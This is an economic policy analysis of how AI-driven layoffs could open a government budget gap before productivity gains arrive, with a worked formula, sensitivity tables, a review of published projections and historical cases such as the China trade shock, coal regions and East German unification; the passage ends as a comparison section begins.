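Whether an automating firm expands depends heavily on whether its customers want more of what it sells. Suppose labor accounts for 40 percent of the cost of processing an insurance claim, and software halves the labor needed at almost no cost. The insurer's cost per claim falls by 20 percent. Even if it passes the whole saving on to customers, it would need to process twice as many claims to keep all its clerks busy, and cheaper processing doesn't cause more accidents. Payroll processing and tax filing are similar. Medical scans were different, because doctors had many more patients to scan once the reading got faster. Job losses are most likely to come before output gains in services that people need a fixed amount of.

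The firm must also be able to lay people off without redesigning the business. The J-curve and the factory story both describe technologies that needed years of redesign, which delayed job losses as well as output gains. An AI system that could take over a whole job, with the same inputs and deadlines, would remove that delay for job losses. Layoffs could begin at once, while gains that depend on redesign, such as new services, would still take years. More capable AI agents could therefore widen the gap by making replacement easier, unless they speed up redesign by as much.

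Total output then depends on how long the displaced workers stay out of work, and the speed of automation matters most here. A few hundred claims clerks can find other office jobs, but if every large insurer automates in the same year, tens of thousands of clerks apply for the same openings, some of them in occupations that are also automating. Even the $10,000 software lowers the country's output for the year if displaced workers take longer than 47 weeks to find new jobs.

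The central bank can shorten displaced workers' search for jobs by cutting interest rates, which encourages spending and hiring, but only if inflation is low enough. Furman notes that the AI boom came when the economy was already near full employment and inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target, so the appropriate response was higher rates. If layoffs began while data center construction was still pushing up prices, the Federal Reserve would have less room to cut rates.

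A surge in output may never come at all. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Jones showing that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers, perhaps because each new technology replaced the fading contribution of an older one. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. But if AI only keeps growth at its usual pace, there will be no surge to cover the costs of displacement, and governments that borrowed while waiting for one will have to raise taxes or cut spending.

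## How large could the gap be?

A simple formula can put a number on the gap in a single year, as a share of GDP:

Gap = W × D × (tL + r × b − k × tK) − tY × g

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Labor share of GDP | 0.57 | The share in ITIF's model |
| D | Share of labor income that disappears | 0.05 | An assumption, equal to about 8 million workers on average pay |
| tL | Tax rate on wages | 0.30 | Federal taxes take 26.4 percent of the cost of a $100,000 job, and a 5 percent state income tax takes almost 5 percent more |
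| r | Share of displaced workers who receive benefits | 0.5 | An assumption |
| b | Benefits as a share of former pay | 0.4 | A little under the usual half, because states cap benefits |
| k | Share of the saved wages that becomes profit the same governments can tax | 0.5 | An assumption |
| tK | Tax rate on that profit | 0.15 | The rate Dynan and colleagues use for AI income |
| tY | Tax rate on extra output | 0.27 | Roughly the share of GDP that federal, state and local governments collect together |
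| g | Extra output from automation | 0 at first | Changes from year to year |

With these values, wages worth 2.85 percent of GDP disappear (0.57 × 0.05). For each dollar of lost wages, governments lose 30 cents in tax, pay out 20 cents in benefits, and collect 7.5 cents on the new profits, for a net cost of 42.5 cents. Before any extra output arrives, the gap is 0.0285 × 0.425, or 1.2 percent of GDP.

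CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects federal revenue of $5.6 trillion for fiscal year 2026, or 17.5 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. In an economy of that size, governments would lose $273 billion a year in wage taxes, pay $182 billion in benefits, and collect an extra $68 billion from the tax on profits. The resulting gap would be about $390 billion a year, or a fifth of the federal deficit that CBO expects for 2026.

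Each extra 1 percent of GDP yields 0.27 percent of GDP in tax. To close the gap, output has to rise about 4.5 percent above the level it would have reached anyway (1.21 ÷ 0.27), which equals more than two extra years of ordinary American growth.

The 30 percent tax rate is about right for the well-paid office workers whom RAND expects AI to replace, but it is high for the average worker. If taxes on labor provide two thirds to three quarters of federal revenue, they take 20 to 23 percent of labor income, and state income taxes bring the total to about 25 percent. At that rate the gap is 1.1 percent of GDP.

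### How long it would last

In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, AI raises total factor productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, and after ten years GDP is about 5 percent higher than it would otherwise be, or roughly 0.5 percent for each year. Suppose this extra growth starts only in the third year, because firms need time to reorganize, while all the job losses come at the start.

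| Year | Extra output, percent of GDP | Gap, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 0 |

The gap closes in year 11. By then it totals 7.3 percent of GDP, about $2.3 trillion in an economy of today's size. A third of that falls in the first two years.

This calculation assumes that nobody who loses a job ever works again, which is far too gloomy. If half of the displaced workers regain their old pay after two years, the gap closes in year 7 and costs 3.5 percent of GDP. (In that case, g should cover only output beyond those workers' wages. Otherwise the formula would count the tax on their pay twice.)

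### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the main case.

| Change from the main case | Largest yearly gap, percent of GDP | Year the gap closes | Total cost, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 11 | 7.3 |
| Job losses come evenly over five years | 0.8 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Job losses come evenly over ten years | 0.2 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Output gains begin in year 1 | 1.1 | 9 | 4.8 |
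| Output gains begin in year 6 | 1.2 | 14 | 10.9 |
| Output gains add 1 percent of GDP a year | 1.2 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Output gains add 0.25 percent of GDP a year | 1.2 | 20 | 12.7 |
| Half the displaced regain their old pay after two years | 1.2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| All the displaced find work after two years at 15 percent less pay | 1.2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Extra output yields 15 percent in tax, not 27 | 1.2 | 19 | 11.6 |

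Slower job losses make the gap much smaller along the way, but it closes no sooner because the same number of jobs have gone by year 10. Losing 5 percent of labor income over ten years costs a quarter as much as losing it at once, even before counting the people who would retire or change fields in the meantime.

The formula also gives the fastest rate of job loss that new tax revenue can cover. Output gains of 0.5 percent of GDP a year bring in 0.135 percent of GDP in new tax each year, enough to cover the loss of about 0.56 percent of labor income a year, or roughly 900,000 workers who lose their jobs and do not find others. If net losses are faster, the gap keeps widening for as long as they continue. The 10 to 15 percent of work hours that Wenger expects AI to displace over 15 years would exceed this rate, but only if none of the displaced workers found other work.

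Each year of delay in the output gains costs another 1.2 percent of GDP, or about $390 billion, because nothing offsets the full gap until the gains arrive.

The size of the gap depends most on re-employment, because workers who return to work at lower pay still pay most of their former taxes and stop drawing benefits. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the largest losses among people who change occupation. At a loss of 15 percent, the remaining cost is 0.1 percent of GDP a year, which the first year of output gains more than covers.

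How long displaced workers would take to find jobs is much less certain. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers imply that a worker displaced by AI would take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for an ordinary search. If every displaced worker matched their old pay after eight months, the total cost would be 0.8 percent of GDP. These answers measure public expectations, and neither the public nor economists have experienced mass AI layoffs.

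The main case differs most from current American law on benefits. In the main case, governments pay 20 cents for every dollar of lost wages, year after year. Under existing rules, unemployment benefits would cost about $50 billion if half of the 8 million displaced workers drew the average $469 a week for the full 26 weeks, and then the payments would stop. Medicaid and food aid would add to that cost. Without any benefits, the gap is 0.8 percent of GDP in the first year and 0.6 percent in the second. It closes in year 7 and totals 2.7 percent of GDP.

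In this case the gap closes on the same date as when half the displaced workers regain their old pay. The two cases would look almost the same in budget figures alone, although in one 4 million people are back at work and in the other 8 million have neither a job nor unemployment benefits. The main case is closer to what would happen if Congress extended benefits for years, or in a country with a more generous welfare state.

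### The same shock in one state

For a single state, the numbers change a great deal. Suppose the state loses 7 cents of tax on each dollar of lost wages, through a 5 percent income tax and lower sales tax receipts as households spend less. Only a tenth of the saved wages becomes profit that the state can tax, at 5 percent, because most of the money goes to vendors and shareholders elsewhere. With the same benefit assumptions as before, the gap is:

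0.57 × 0.05 × (0.07 + 0.20 − 0.005) = 0.76 percent of the state's GDP

Three quarters of the gap is benefits, most of which the unemployment insurance (UI) trust fund or the federal government would pay. Excluding benefits, the state's general budget loses 0.19 percent of the state's GDP each year, or about $930 million in a state with a $500 billion economy.

States collect taxes worth only about 5 percent of GDP, so this loss, though small next to the main case, would take nearly 4 percent of the state's tax revenue. If the state's economy depended heavily on office work and it lost 10 percent of its labor income, it would lose over 7 percent of its tax revenue. The UI trust fund would face a separate bill of about $780 million in the first year. Nationally, the $50 billion in unemployment benefits would use up two thirds of all the states' reserves.

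Output gains would help the state only if they occurred inside its borders. If its economy gained 0.5 percent a year from the third year and the state collected 5 percent of the gain, its gap would close in year 10. A state that lost office jobs but gained few AI firms or data centers might grow at half that pace, and its gap would last until year 17. The state would have to cover the shortfalls as they arose, and in the faster case they would add up to about 1 percent of its GDP, or a fifth of a year's tax revenue.

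### What the formula leaves out

Weaker demand would make the gap larger. Even after accounting for lower taxes and new benefits, displaced households have about 1.4 percent of GDP less to spend. If they cut their spending by 60 cents for each dollar of lost income, and the people who receive the new profits don't immediately spend more, demand falls by almost 0.9 percent of GDP. Tax revenue then falls by another 0.2 percent of GDP, which adds about a fifth to the first-year gap. Further layoffs at shops and restaurants would widen the gap more, while interest rate cuts by the Federal Reserve would offset some of the increase.

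At a rate of 4 percent, interest on the accumulated borrowing in the main case would also cost at least 0.3 percent of GDP a year by year 11. The extra revenue would not cover both the gap and the interest until about year 14.

Lower prices would shrink the formula's last term. If output rose by 4.5 percent while competition among AI firms pushed prices down by about the same amount, tax receipts would barely change. That competition would also bring k close to zero, which makes the first-year gap 1.4 percent of GDP.

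The formula's most favorable assumption is that governments use all the tax on extra output to close the gap. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, show what happens when governments don't. Their model covers the 27 European Union countries and divides each economy into a market sector and public services such as health care and education. In their main scenario, the share of tasks that capital performs rises by 5 percentage points in the market sector and by 2.5 points in public services. Each newly automated task costs 20 percent less at first.

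Output grows by 12 percent, yet the deficit before interest rises by nearly one percentage point of total value added. This happens because income shifts from labor to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Richer households also want more health care and education, so public services keep their share of the economy rather than shrinking to offset the lost revenue. If governments instead hold services at their original level, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Services can grow by up to 7.3 percent without enlarging the deficit, but households would demand growth of 11.3 percent.

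Bastani and colleagues compare the economy before and after automation, leaving out unemployment and gradual adoption, so their model has no timing gap. Their result bears on the last years of the worked example, when governments expect to benefit from the extra output. American history suggests similar pressure. Dynan and colleagues find that federal revenue, and most spending apart from Social Security and the large health programs, has shown no trend relative to GDP over several decades. Congress has tended to spend the proceeds of growth or return them as tax cuts. If governments used a third of the tax on extra output in these ways, the gap in the main case would last until year 16 and cost 10 percent of GDP.

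### What published projections cover

Most published projections show AI improving the federal budget. The best known are by Dynan and colleagues, Harris and colleagues, and the Budget Lab at Yale, whose debt scenarios Axios covers in *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). CBO also includes a small AI effect in its official projections.

| Projection | Period | Job losses | Extra growth | Effect on the federal budget |
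|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | 30 years | None in two scenarios; 2 percent of workers over ten years in the third; 6 percent over thirty years in the fourth | GDP 16 percent higher after thirty years in the first three scenarios, 35 percent in the fourth | Debt lower by 39 percent of GDP in the first scenario and by 49 percent in each of the others, against a projected 175 percent |
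| Harris and colleagues | To 2036 | About 6 million fewer workers in the disruptive scenarios | An exceptionally large productivity boost | Deficit falls from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP before offsetting costs |
| Budget Lab at Yale, May 2026 | To 2035 | None, or a fall in labor force participation | Productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent | Debt of 100, 108 or 112 percent of GDP, against 118 percent without an AI boom |
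| CBO | Ten years | No wave of displacement | 0.1 percentage points a year of total factor productivity growth | Already part of the official projections |

Dynan and colleagues construct four scenarios by adding faster growth to CBO's long-term projections. In the first, everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, the same extra income goes only to the richest fifth of households. The third adds job losses. In the fourth, growth is twice as fast, but all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital.

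Higher tax revenue explains little of the improvement in debt. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 percentage points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. For instance, the pensions of people already retired rise with prices, not wages. Another 7 points come from the effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from revenue that grows faster than GDP. The savings from slower spending growth build up over decades, so they would do little for a government in its third year of lost wage taxes.

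The pace of job loss in these scenarios is also slow. Losing 2 percent of workers over ten years, or 6 percent over thirty, is 0.2 percent a year. In the worked formula, each year's losses add about 0.05 percent of GDP to the gap, while output gains of 0.5 percent a year bring in 0.135 percent. If the gains start at once, no gap opens. With a two-year delay, a gap opens, closes in year 4 and totals less than 0.2 percent of GDP. The scenarios give optimistic budget results partly because they rule out the conditions that would produce a large timing gap. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the cost of Medicaid and food aid for people who lose their jobs.

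Harris and colleagues compare four ten-year simulations: a traditional productivity boom, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. Bove (2026) reports in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* that the boom could cut the 2036 deficit by $2.2 trillion. The offsetting costs include benefits for about 3 million more people of retirement age, because AI helps people live longer, and roughly $60 billion in extra interest. Pringle (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* that the offsets remove between half and two thirds of the improvement.

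Job losses alone, even on a harsh estimate, would not cancel a boom of that size. Six million workers are about 3.5 percent of the labor force, and by the worked formula, losing their wages would cost about 0.85 percent of GDP a year, or $400 billion in the economy CBO projects for 2036. That is less than a fifth of the $2.2 trillion. The favorable result for 2036 is much less reassuring about 2028 or 2029, when productivity gains would still be small but layoffs might already be substantial.

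The Budget Lab at Yale comes closest to estimating the fiscal cost of displacement. It took its growth assumption from a survey of economists and AI experts. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, gives the economists' median expectation for productivity growth from 2025 to 2030 as 2.5 percent a year. If displaced workers quickly find other jobs, federal debt stays near today's level, at 100.3 percent of GDP in 2035. If labor force participation falls and the government spends $5,500 a year on each displaced worker, about what it now spends per unemployed person, debt reaches 108 percent. If it spends about $42,000 per worker, the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112 percent.

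Displacement uses up 44 percent of the improvement in debt with little support and 66 percent with generous support. Raising the payment almost eightfold adds only 4 points of GDP to the debt. The 8 points added even with little support come mostly from lost work, which lowers output and taxes. This fits the worked formula, where lost wage taxes are the largest item. It also weakens the idea that Washington could protect the budget just by withholding support.

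Estimates of the Yale effect differ. Axios reports that the 2035 deficit falls from 6.2 to 3.7 percent of GDP with full employment, an improvement of 2.5 points. Gaudette and Moller give 1.6 points, or 0.8 after allowing for displacement, perhaps because they use a different measure of the deficit.

The Yale scenarios' debt figures for 2035 cover borrowing from every earlier year, including the gap years. But the productivity boom begins immediately in every scenario, and a single figure for 2035 doesn't show how much of the borrowing came early. Two years of the main-case gap would add 2.4 percent of GDP to debt, which is small compared with the difference between 118 and 100 percent.

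CBO's assumption is the least favorable for a government waiting for growth. It adds 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make GDP about 1 percent larger after a decade if the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues is scaled down to match. At that rate, the gap in the worked example would last until year 47, when most of the displaced workers would have retired and the formula would no longer mean much. CBO also expects most of the productivity gains to come in later years, as more businesses adopt generative AI.

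Gaudette and Moller made their own estimate by combining projections from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, with CBO's rules of thumb. AI reduces federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035, little more than one year of the worked gap. (Their memo gives the cut in the 2035 deficit as 0.3 points of GDP in the text and 0.1 in an endnote. Either is small.)

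Even a strong productivity boom takes time to produce revenue. Reason estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, similar to the late 1990s, would raise federal revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. If the added revenue rose evenly between those dates, and state and local taxes grew in proportion, the combined gain would not match the gap in the worked example until around 2030, or later if the boom started late.

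Korinek and colleagues, who published their study through the Anthropic Institute, do look closely at the next few years. They model the American economy month by month to 2030. AI takes over some tasks in office and professional jobs, and the displaced workers look for new ones, often in other occupations. They report three scenarios:

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
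| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

The scenarios don't include budget estimates, but the tax rates from the worked example give a rough idea of the gap. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is nearly the same as without AI, because higher pay in jobs such as construction makes up for losses in office work. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Taxing that increase at 15 percent would raise about 5 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, several times the cost of unemployment benefits. Keeping office and professional workers' incomes on their earlier path would cost more than twice what the tax would raise.

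In Korinek and colleagues' model, output and displacement rise together because a task becomes more productive as soon as it moves to AI. The model also leaves out the effect of job losses on demand. It therefore cannot produce a long delay between layoffs and output gains, even though it covers the relevant years.

One of their variations comes closer. It keeps the substantial scenario's AI capability and adoption, but assumes that most AI use replaces workers, no new tasks appear, displaced workers take longer to find jobs, and capital expands slowly. GDP in 2030 is still 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labor income is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP, so capital income is higher by 11.5 percent of GDP. At the worked example's tax rates, governments lose 1.3 percent of GDP in wage taxes and gain 1.7 percent in capital taxes. If half of the extra capital income escaped tax, they would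 lose a net 0.4 percent of GDP.

Those figures include the full 7.2 percent of extra output. If that output arrived two years after the wages disappeared, and half of the lost wages became taxable profit, governments would be short by about 1 percent of GDP in each of the two years, not counting any benefits they paid.

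## What happened to public budgets where industry collapsed?

AI has not yet displaced a large share of any country's wage earners, but several countries have had a region lose its main industry within a few years. The causes were mostly cheap imports, falling coal prices and a sudden change of currency, while automation played a smaller part. The cause mattered less for public budgets than the fact that workers went from earning wages to drawing benefits and most of the old jobs never came back.

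### American factory towns after 2000

American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007 (Feler and Senses, 2017, *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*). Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 million to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The losses were very uneven. Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewelry, faced some of the strongest competition, while Orlando, which depends on tourism, faced almost none.

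Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), measured the damage from Chinese imports by comparing 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They divided the growth in Chinese imports of each product among the zones in proportion to each zone's share of that industry's American workers, then divided each zone's total by its number of workers. Suppose a zone with 100,000 workers employs 5 percent of the country's furniture makers. If imports of Chinese furniture rise by $2 billion, the zone's share is $100 million, or $1,000 per worker. To separate China's growth from troubles that began in American industry, they used China's exports to other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States.

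After 2000, Chinese imports per worker rose by roughly $1,000 more in a heavily exposed US commuting zone than in a lightly exposed one. Relative to the less exposed zone, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, and annual government benefits rose by about $58 per resident.

| Program | Extra yearly benefits per resident |
|---|---|
| Medicare, Medicaid and other medical benefits | $18.27 |
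| Social Security retirement | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability | $8.40 |
| Food aid, cash welfare and Supplemental Security Income | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lose jobs to imports | $0.23 |
| All benefits, including smaller programs | $57.73 |

Unemployment benefits and Trade Adjustment Assistance made up only 6 percent of the increase, while medical, retirement and disability benefits made up 64 percent. The estimates for medical and unemployment benefits are imprecise. The method also compares the beginning of a period with its end, so it would miss a burst of unemployment claims in between.

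About a quarter of the people who lost work were counted as unemployed, and the rest left the labor force. Among those aged 50 to 64, 84 percent left. About one in ten of the people who lost work began receiving Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), which pays people whose health prevents them from working and also gives them Medicare.

Working-age adults are about two thirds of the population, so $58 per resident is roughly $90 per working-age adult, or 16 cents for each dollar of lost wages. Spending in the factory towns suggests that the worked example's main case, which assumed 20 cents year after year, is closer to reality than it seemed. American unemployment benefits normally stop within 26 weeks, but spending in these towns continued through retirement, disability and health care programs.

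The growth in Chinese competition leveled off around 2010. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed areas exposed to it through 2019 and found that the share of adults with jobs had not recovered. Benefits per resident were still higher there than elsewhere, mostly because of Social Security and Medicare, and programs for poor households had barely responded. Benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income.

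*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used individual workers' records and found that after 2010 the exposed zones gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. The new jobs went mostly to other people, especially young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs. The former factory workers usually stayed in the area, and they were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs. Since few people left, the share of residents with jobs still fell relative to other places.

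For a government, this is only a partial recovery. The new workers pay taxes, but many work in shops, restaurants, schools and local health care, where pay is lower, and the older workers' benefits continue. Autor and colleagues think that many of the new jobs serve local families and older residents who no longer work. If so, pensions and Medicare payments from Washington help keep the new workers employed.

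### What local governments lost

Federal programs sent more money to the residents of exposed areas, but the local governments that ran their schools and buses got no comparable increase. American local governments raise about 61 percent of their revenue themselves, and states provide most of the rest. Property tax is by far the largest local tax.

Feler and Senses found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered home values by 5.4 percent and local governments' own revenue per resident by 2.9 percent. Revenue fell less than home values partly because local officials often raise the effective tax rate when home values drop. State and federal aid did not change on average, so local governments cut services.

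| Service | Change in spending per resident |
|---|---|
| Public welfare | −7.7% |
| Public housing | −6.8% |
| Public transport | −2.4% |
| Education | −0.9% |
| Police and fire protection | No significant change |

Local governments made their largest cuts to the services poor people use most, just as more residents became poor. Property crime rose by 3.5 percent, and schools had more students per teacher. Local governments spent about $44 less per resident, while benefit programs paid about $58 more.

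State aid was least reliable where residents needed it most. It could cushion a zone's loss of income if the rest of the state had not lost income too. When the rest of the state also lost income, the state's own revenue fell, and so did its aid to local governments. Zones often lost income at the same time as the rest of their state because zones in the same state tended to face similar competition.

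*A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) confirmed the original study's main results and examined how local governments coped. Much of the cut fell on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and local governments also held less cash and fewer investments. A town can put off a new school roof for several years, so its budget may look healthier early in a shock than it really is.

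### American coal counties

Two oil shocks in the 1970s pushed up energy prices, and coal mining employment grew from 140,600 in 1969 to 263,600 in 1979. Coal prices then began a long fall, and by 2000 only 80,400 mining jobs remained. Autor and colleagues (2021) found that this decline was still holding down employment rates in coal areas in 2006, 26 years after it began. It had little effect on the size of the working-age population during its first two decades.

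Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, used the coal boom and bust to test how much jobs, rather than health, drive disability claims. Oil shocks don't improve people's health, yet disability payments in coal country moved in the opposite direction from earnings. A 10 percent drop in a county's earnings raised SSDI payments by 3 to 4 percent and payments from Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are disabled or elderly, by 4 to 7 percent. Payments responded much more to lasting changes in earnings, which makes sense because applying takes months and applicants have to give up most paid work while they wait.

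*Disability Insurance and Great Recession* notes that there is little evidence that severe disability itself becomes more common in downturns. Many miners had real injuries but had worked with them while the mines were open. When the mines closed, the federal government replaced part of their income.

Governments in coal country faced an extra risk because they taxed the coal as well as the people who mined it. Many states charge a severance tax on minerals taken out of the ground, and some share the proceeds with counties and schools. In West Virginia, severance taxes raised $483 million in 2011, or 12 percent of the state's general revenue, and $262 million in 2016, or 6 percent (Morris, Kaufman and Doshi 2020, *Revenue at Risk in Coal-Reliant Counties*).

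Mining jobs in West Virginia, Ohio and Kentucky fell by more than half over those five years. In Mingo County, West Virginia, the mines cut more than 900 jobs, but total employment fell by about 3,600, from 8,513 to 4,878. Other causes may have contributed, but a loss that size suggests that shops, trucking companies and suppliers lost jobs as the mines declined.

Tax Policy Center's *Why Local Governments Should Prepare for the Fiscal Effects* describes three of the eight American counties that depend most on coal jobs: Boone in West Virginia, Campbell in Wyoming and Mercer in North Dakota. Morris and colleagues found that coal-related revenue may fund a third or more of the budget in such places. Using data from 27 coal-reliant counties, they estimated that the end of the industry would reduce a county's revenue by about 20 percent on average. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the data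 and excludes further losses from falling home values and other business closures.

Those further losses can lead to more, because a county with less revenue has to raise tax rates or cut services, and either step gives the remaining residents and employers a reason to leave. Brookings' *The Risk of Fiscal Collapse in Coal-Reliant Communities* refers to case studies in which the rapid decline of a dominant industry left local governments unable to raise revenue, repay their debts or provide basic services. Many coal counties also have outstanding bonds, and Morris and colleagues found that the bond documents they reviewed did not properly describe the risk from coal.

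The federal government's costs also lasted for decades. Several companies that had promised pensions to miners went bankrupt, and in 2019, forty years after the peak of the 1970s boom, Congress agreed to put up to $750 million a year into miners' pension and health plans.

### The British coalfields

Britain's state-owned coal industry employed more than 200,000 miners in 1981. A year-long strike against pit closures failed in 1985, and fewer than 20,000 miners were left when the government sold the industry at the end of 1994. In many villages the pit had been almost the only large employer of men.

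Recorded unemployment in the coalfields nevertheless fell between 1981 and 1991. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill (1996), two researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, explained this in *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline* with a kind of bookkeeping:

Jobs lost + natural growth of the workforce = extra unemployed + extra people outside the labor force + net moves away + extra commuting to jobs elsewhere

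Unemployment had not risen, so other changes had to account for the lost jobs. Many men had moved away. Many others had left the labor force, and the census recorded a growing number of them as permanently sick.

In Britain, the benefit rules encouraged laid-off workers to claim incapacity benefits instead of unemployment benefits. In 2006, the long-term incapacity benefit paid £78.50 a week, against £57.45 for the unemployed. It had no time limit, it did not require a job search, and a wife's earnings did not reduce it. A former miner with bad lungs could qualify easily enough, and he had little reason to stay on the unemployment register in a village without jobs. Across Britain, the number of people on incapacity benefits rose from around 700,000 at the end of the 1970s to more than 2.5 million in the early 2000s.

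Beatty and Fothergill compare each area's claims with those in parts of southern England where jobs are plentiful, allow for differences in health, and count the excess as hidden unemployment rather than fraud. Using this method, they and their colleagues estimated in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2007* that about a million people on incapacity benefits would have been working in a fully employed economy. At £78.50 a week, a million claimants cost about £4 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of Britain's GDP at the time. This figure covers all of Britain's old industrial areas but excludes lost taxes and help with rent. In *Jobs, Welfare and Austerity* (2016), Beatty and Fothergill argue that the Treasury was still paying for the job losses of earlier decades through incapacity benefits and payments that top up low wages.

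National grants paid for most local services in Britain, so those services did not collapse when the coal mines closed. From 1990 the national government also pooled the property tax on businesses and shared it out by population, so a council did not lose revenue when its mine closed. The Treasury could afford this support partly because it happened to have revenue from North Sea oil, which peaked at about £12 billion in the 1984–85 fiscal year, during the miners' strike. After 2010 the national government cut its grants, and councils in poorer areas lost the most because they depended on grants the most.

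Jobs returned slowly to the coalfields. By 2004, other industries had replaced about 60 percent of the male mining jobs lost since 1981 (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007). *The State of the Coalfields* (Foden, Fothergill and Gore, 2014) still found only about 50 jobs there for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 67 in Britain as a whole.

### East Germany after 1990

On July 1, 1990, East Germany adopted the West German mark, and its firms had to pay the same wages in the new currency as in the old. Pay then rose quickly toward western levels. Akerlof, Rose, Yellen and Hessenius (1991), in *East Germany in from the Cold*, estimated that only about 8 percent of workers in the big industrial combines worked for firms that could cover even their running costs. Industrial output fell by roughly two thirds. Employment fell by about a third, from about 9.7 million in 1989 to about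 6.3 million in 1993.

At first, many of these people did not appear in the unemployment figures. In the spring of 1991, about 2 million were on short-time pay, which covers part of the wages of employees working reduced hours or none. Hundreds of thousands more were in training or in government-funded jobs. People aged 55 or over could stop working and draw about 65 percent of their former net pay until their pensions began, and more than 800,000 were doing so in 1993.

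Almost all of the money came from the west. According to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, public transfers were about 106 billion marks in 1991 and around 140 billion a year in the mid-1990s, net of the taxes and contributions the east paid. These transfers equaled 4 to 5 percent of western GDP and, in 1991, about half of the east's output.

The national government borrowed much of this, and German public debt rose from about 40 percent of GDP in 1991 to about 60 percent in 1997. It also added a surcharge to income and corporate tax. The rest came largely from social contributions, which are payroll taxes that employers and workers share. In April 1991 the unemployment insurance contribution rose from 4.3 to 6.8 percent of wages. Total social contributions rose from about 35.5 percent in 1990 to 42.1 percent in 1998. Unification was only part of the reason, since 1.7 points of the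 increase paid for new long-term care insurance and the population was aging.

Western German employees paid for much of the east's unemployment and early retirement through payroll taxes, which civil servants and most self-employed people do not pay. Higher payroll taxes also made labor more expensive when Germany was already short of jobs. A government that paid for AI displacement this way would give employers another reason to automate.

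East Germany also shows that fast productivity growth does not necessarily end a region's dependence. Its economy grew by more than 9 percent in both 1993 and 1994, helped by a construction boom that western money started. Output per worker rose from less than half of the western level in 1991 to about two thirds within a few years. But fewer people were working, and pensions and unemployment support still had to cover the rest. The eastern unemployment rate was about 20 percent in 2005. Special federal aid to the eastern regional governments ended in 2019, and most taxpayers stopped paying the surcharge in 2021.

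### Why the long-term benefits cost more

Spending on unemployment benefits looked small in these places because the benefits are temporary. Suppose an American loses a job at 55 and never works again. Unemployment benefits at the average rate cost at most about $12,200 over 26 weeks. If she qualifies for SSDI, the average payment of about $1,630 a month adds up to $235,000 by the time she reaches the full retirement age of 67, and she also gets Medicare after two years. If one person in ten takes this path, as in the factory towns, SSDI costs an average of about $23,000 for every job lost, nearly twice the cost of paying everyone full unemployment benefits.

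Early retirement, by contrast, makes the government pay sooner but hardly changes the lifetime cost. An American who could draw $2,000 a month from Social Security at 67 can choose to take $1,400 from the age of 62. She then receives $84,000 before she turns 67, and the $600 a month she gives up afterward offsets that by the time she is about 79. The timing matters a great deal before productivity gains arrive, because the spending comes while revenue is low and the saving comes a decade or more later.

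A recession does less lasting damage than the loss of an industry. Autor and colleagues compared factory towns with the areas that the Great Recession hit hardest. By 2016, the recession's effect on employment rates in those areas had shrunk to less than a third of its 2009 size, and people were moving in. The effect never fully disappeared, but areas that had lost coal mines or factories had no similar recovery.

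Outside money reached individuals in all four cases but local governments in only two. British councils and East German towns kept their schools and hospitals open because a national government made up for their missing tax base, and eastern towns got better roads and phone lines than they had before. American counties had to rely on their own taxes and on states that were often in financial trouble themselves. The difference came mainly from how each country funds local services, since the American shocks were no worse than the German one.

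### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Only East Germany's collapse was anywhere near the size of the worked example, in which 5 percent of the country's labor income disappears.

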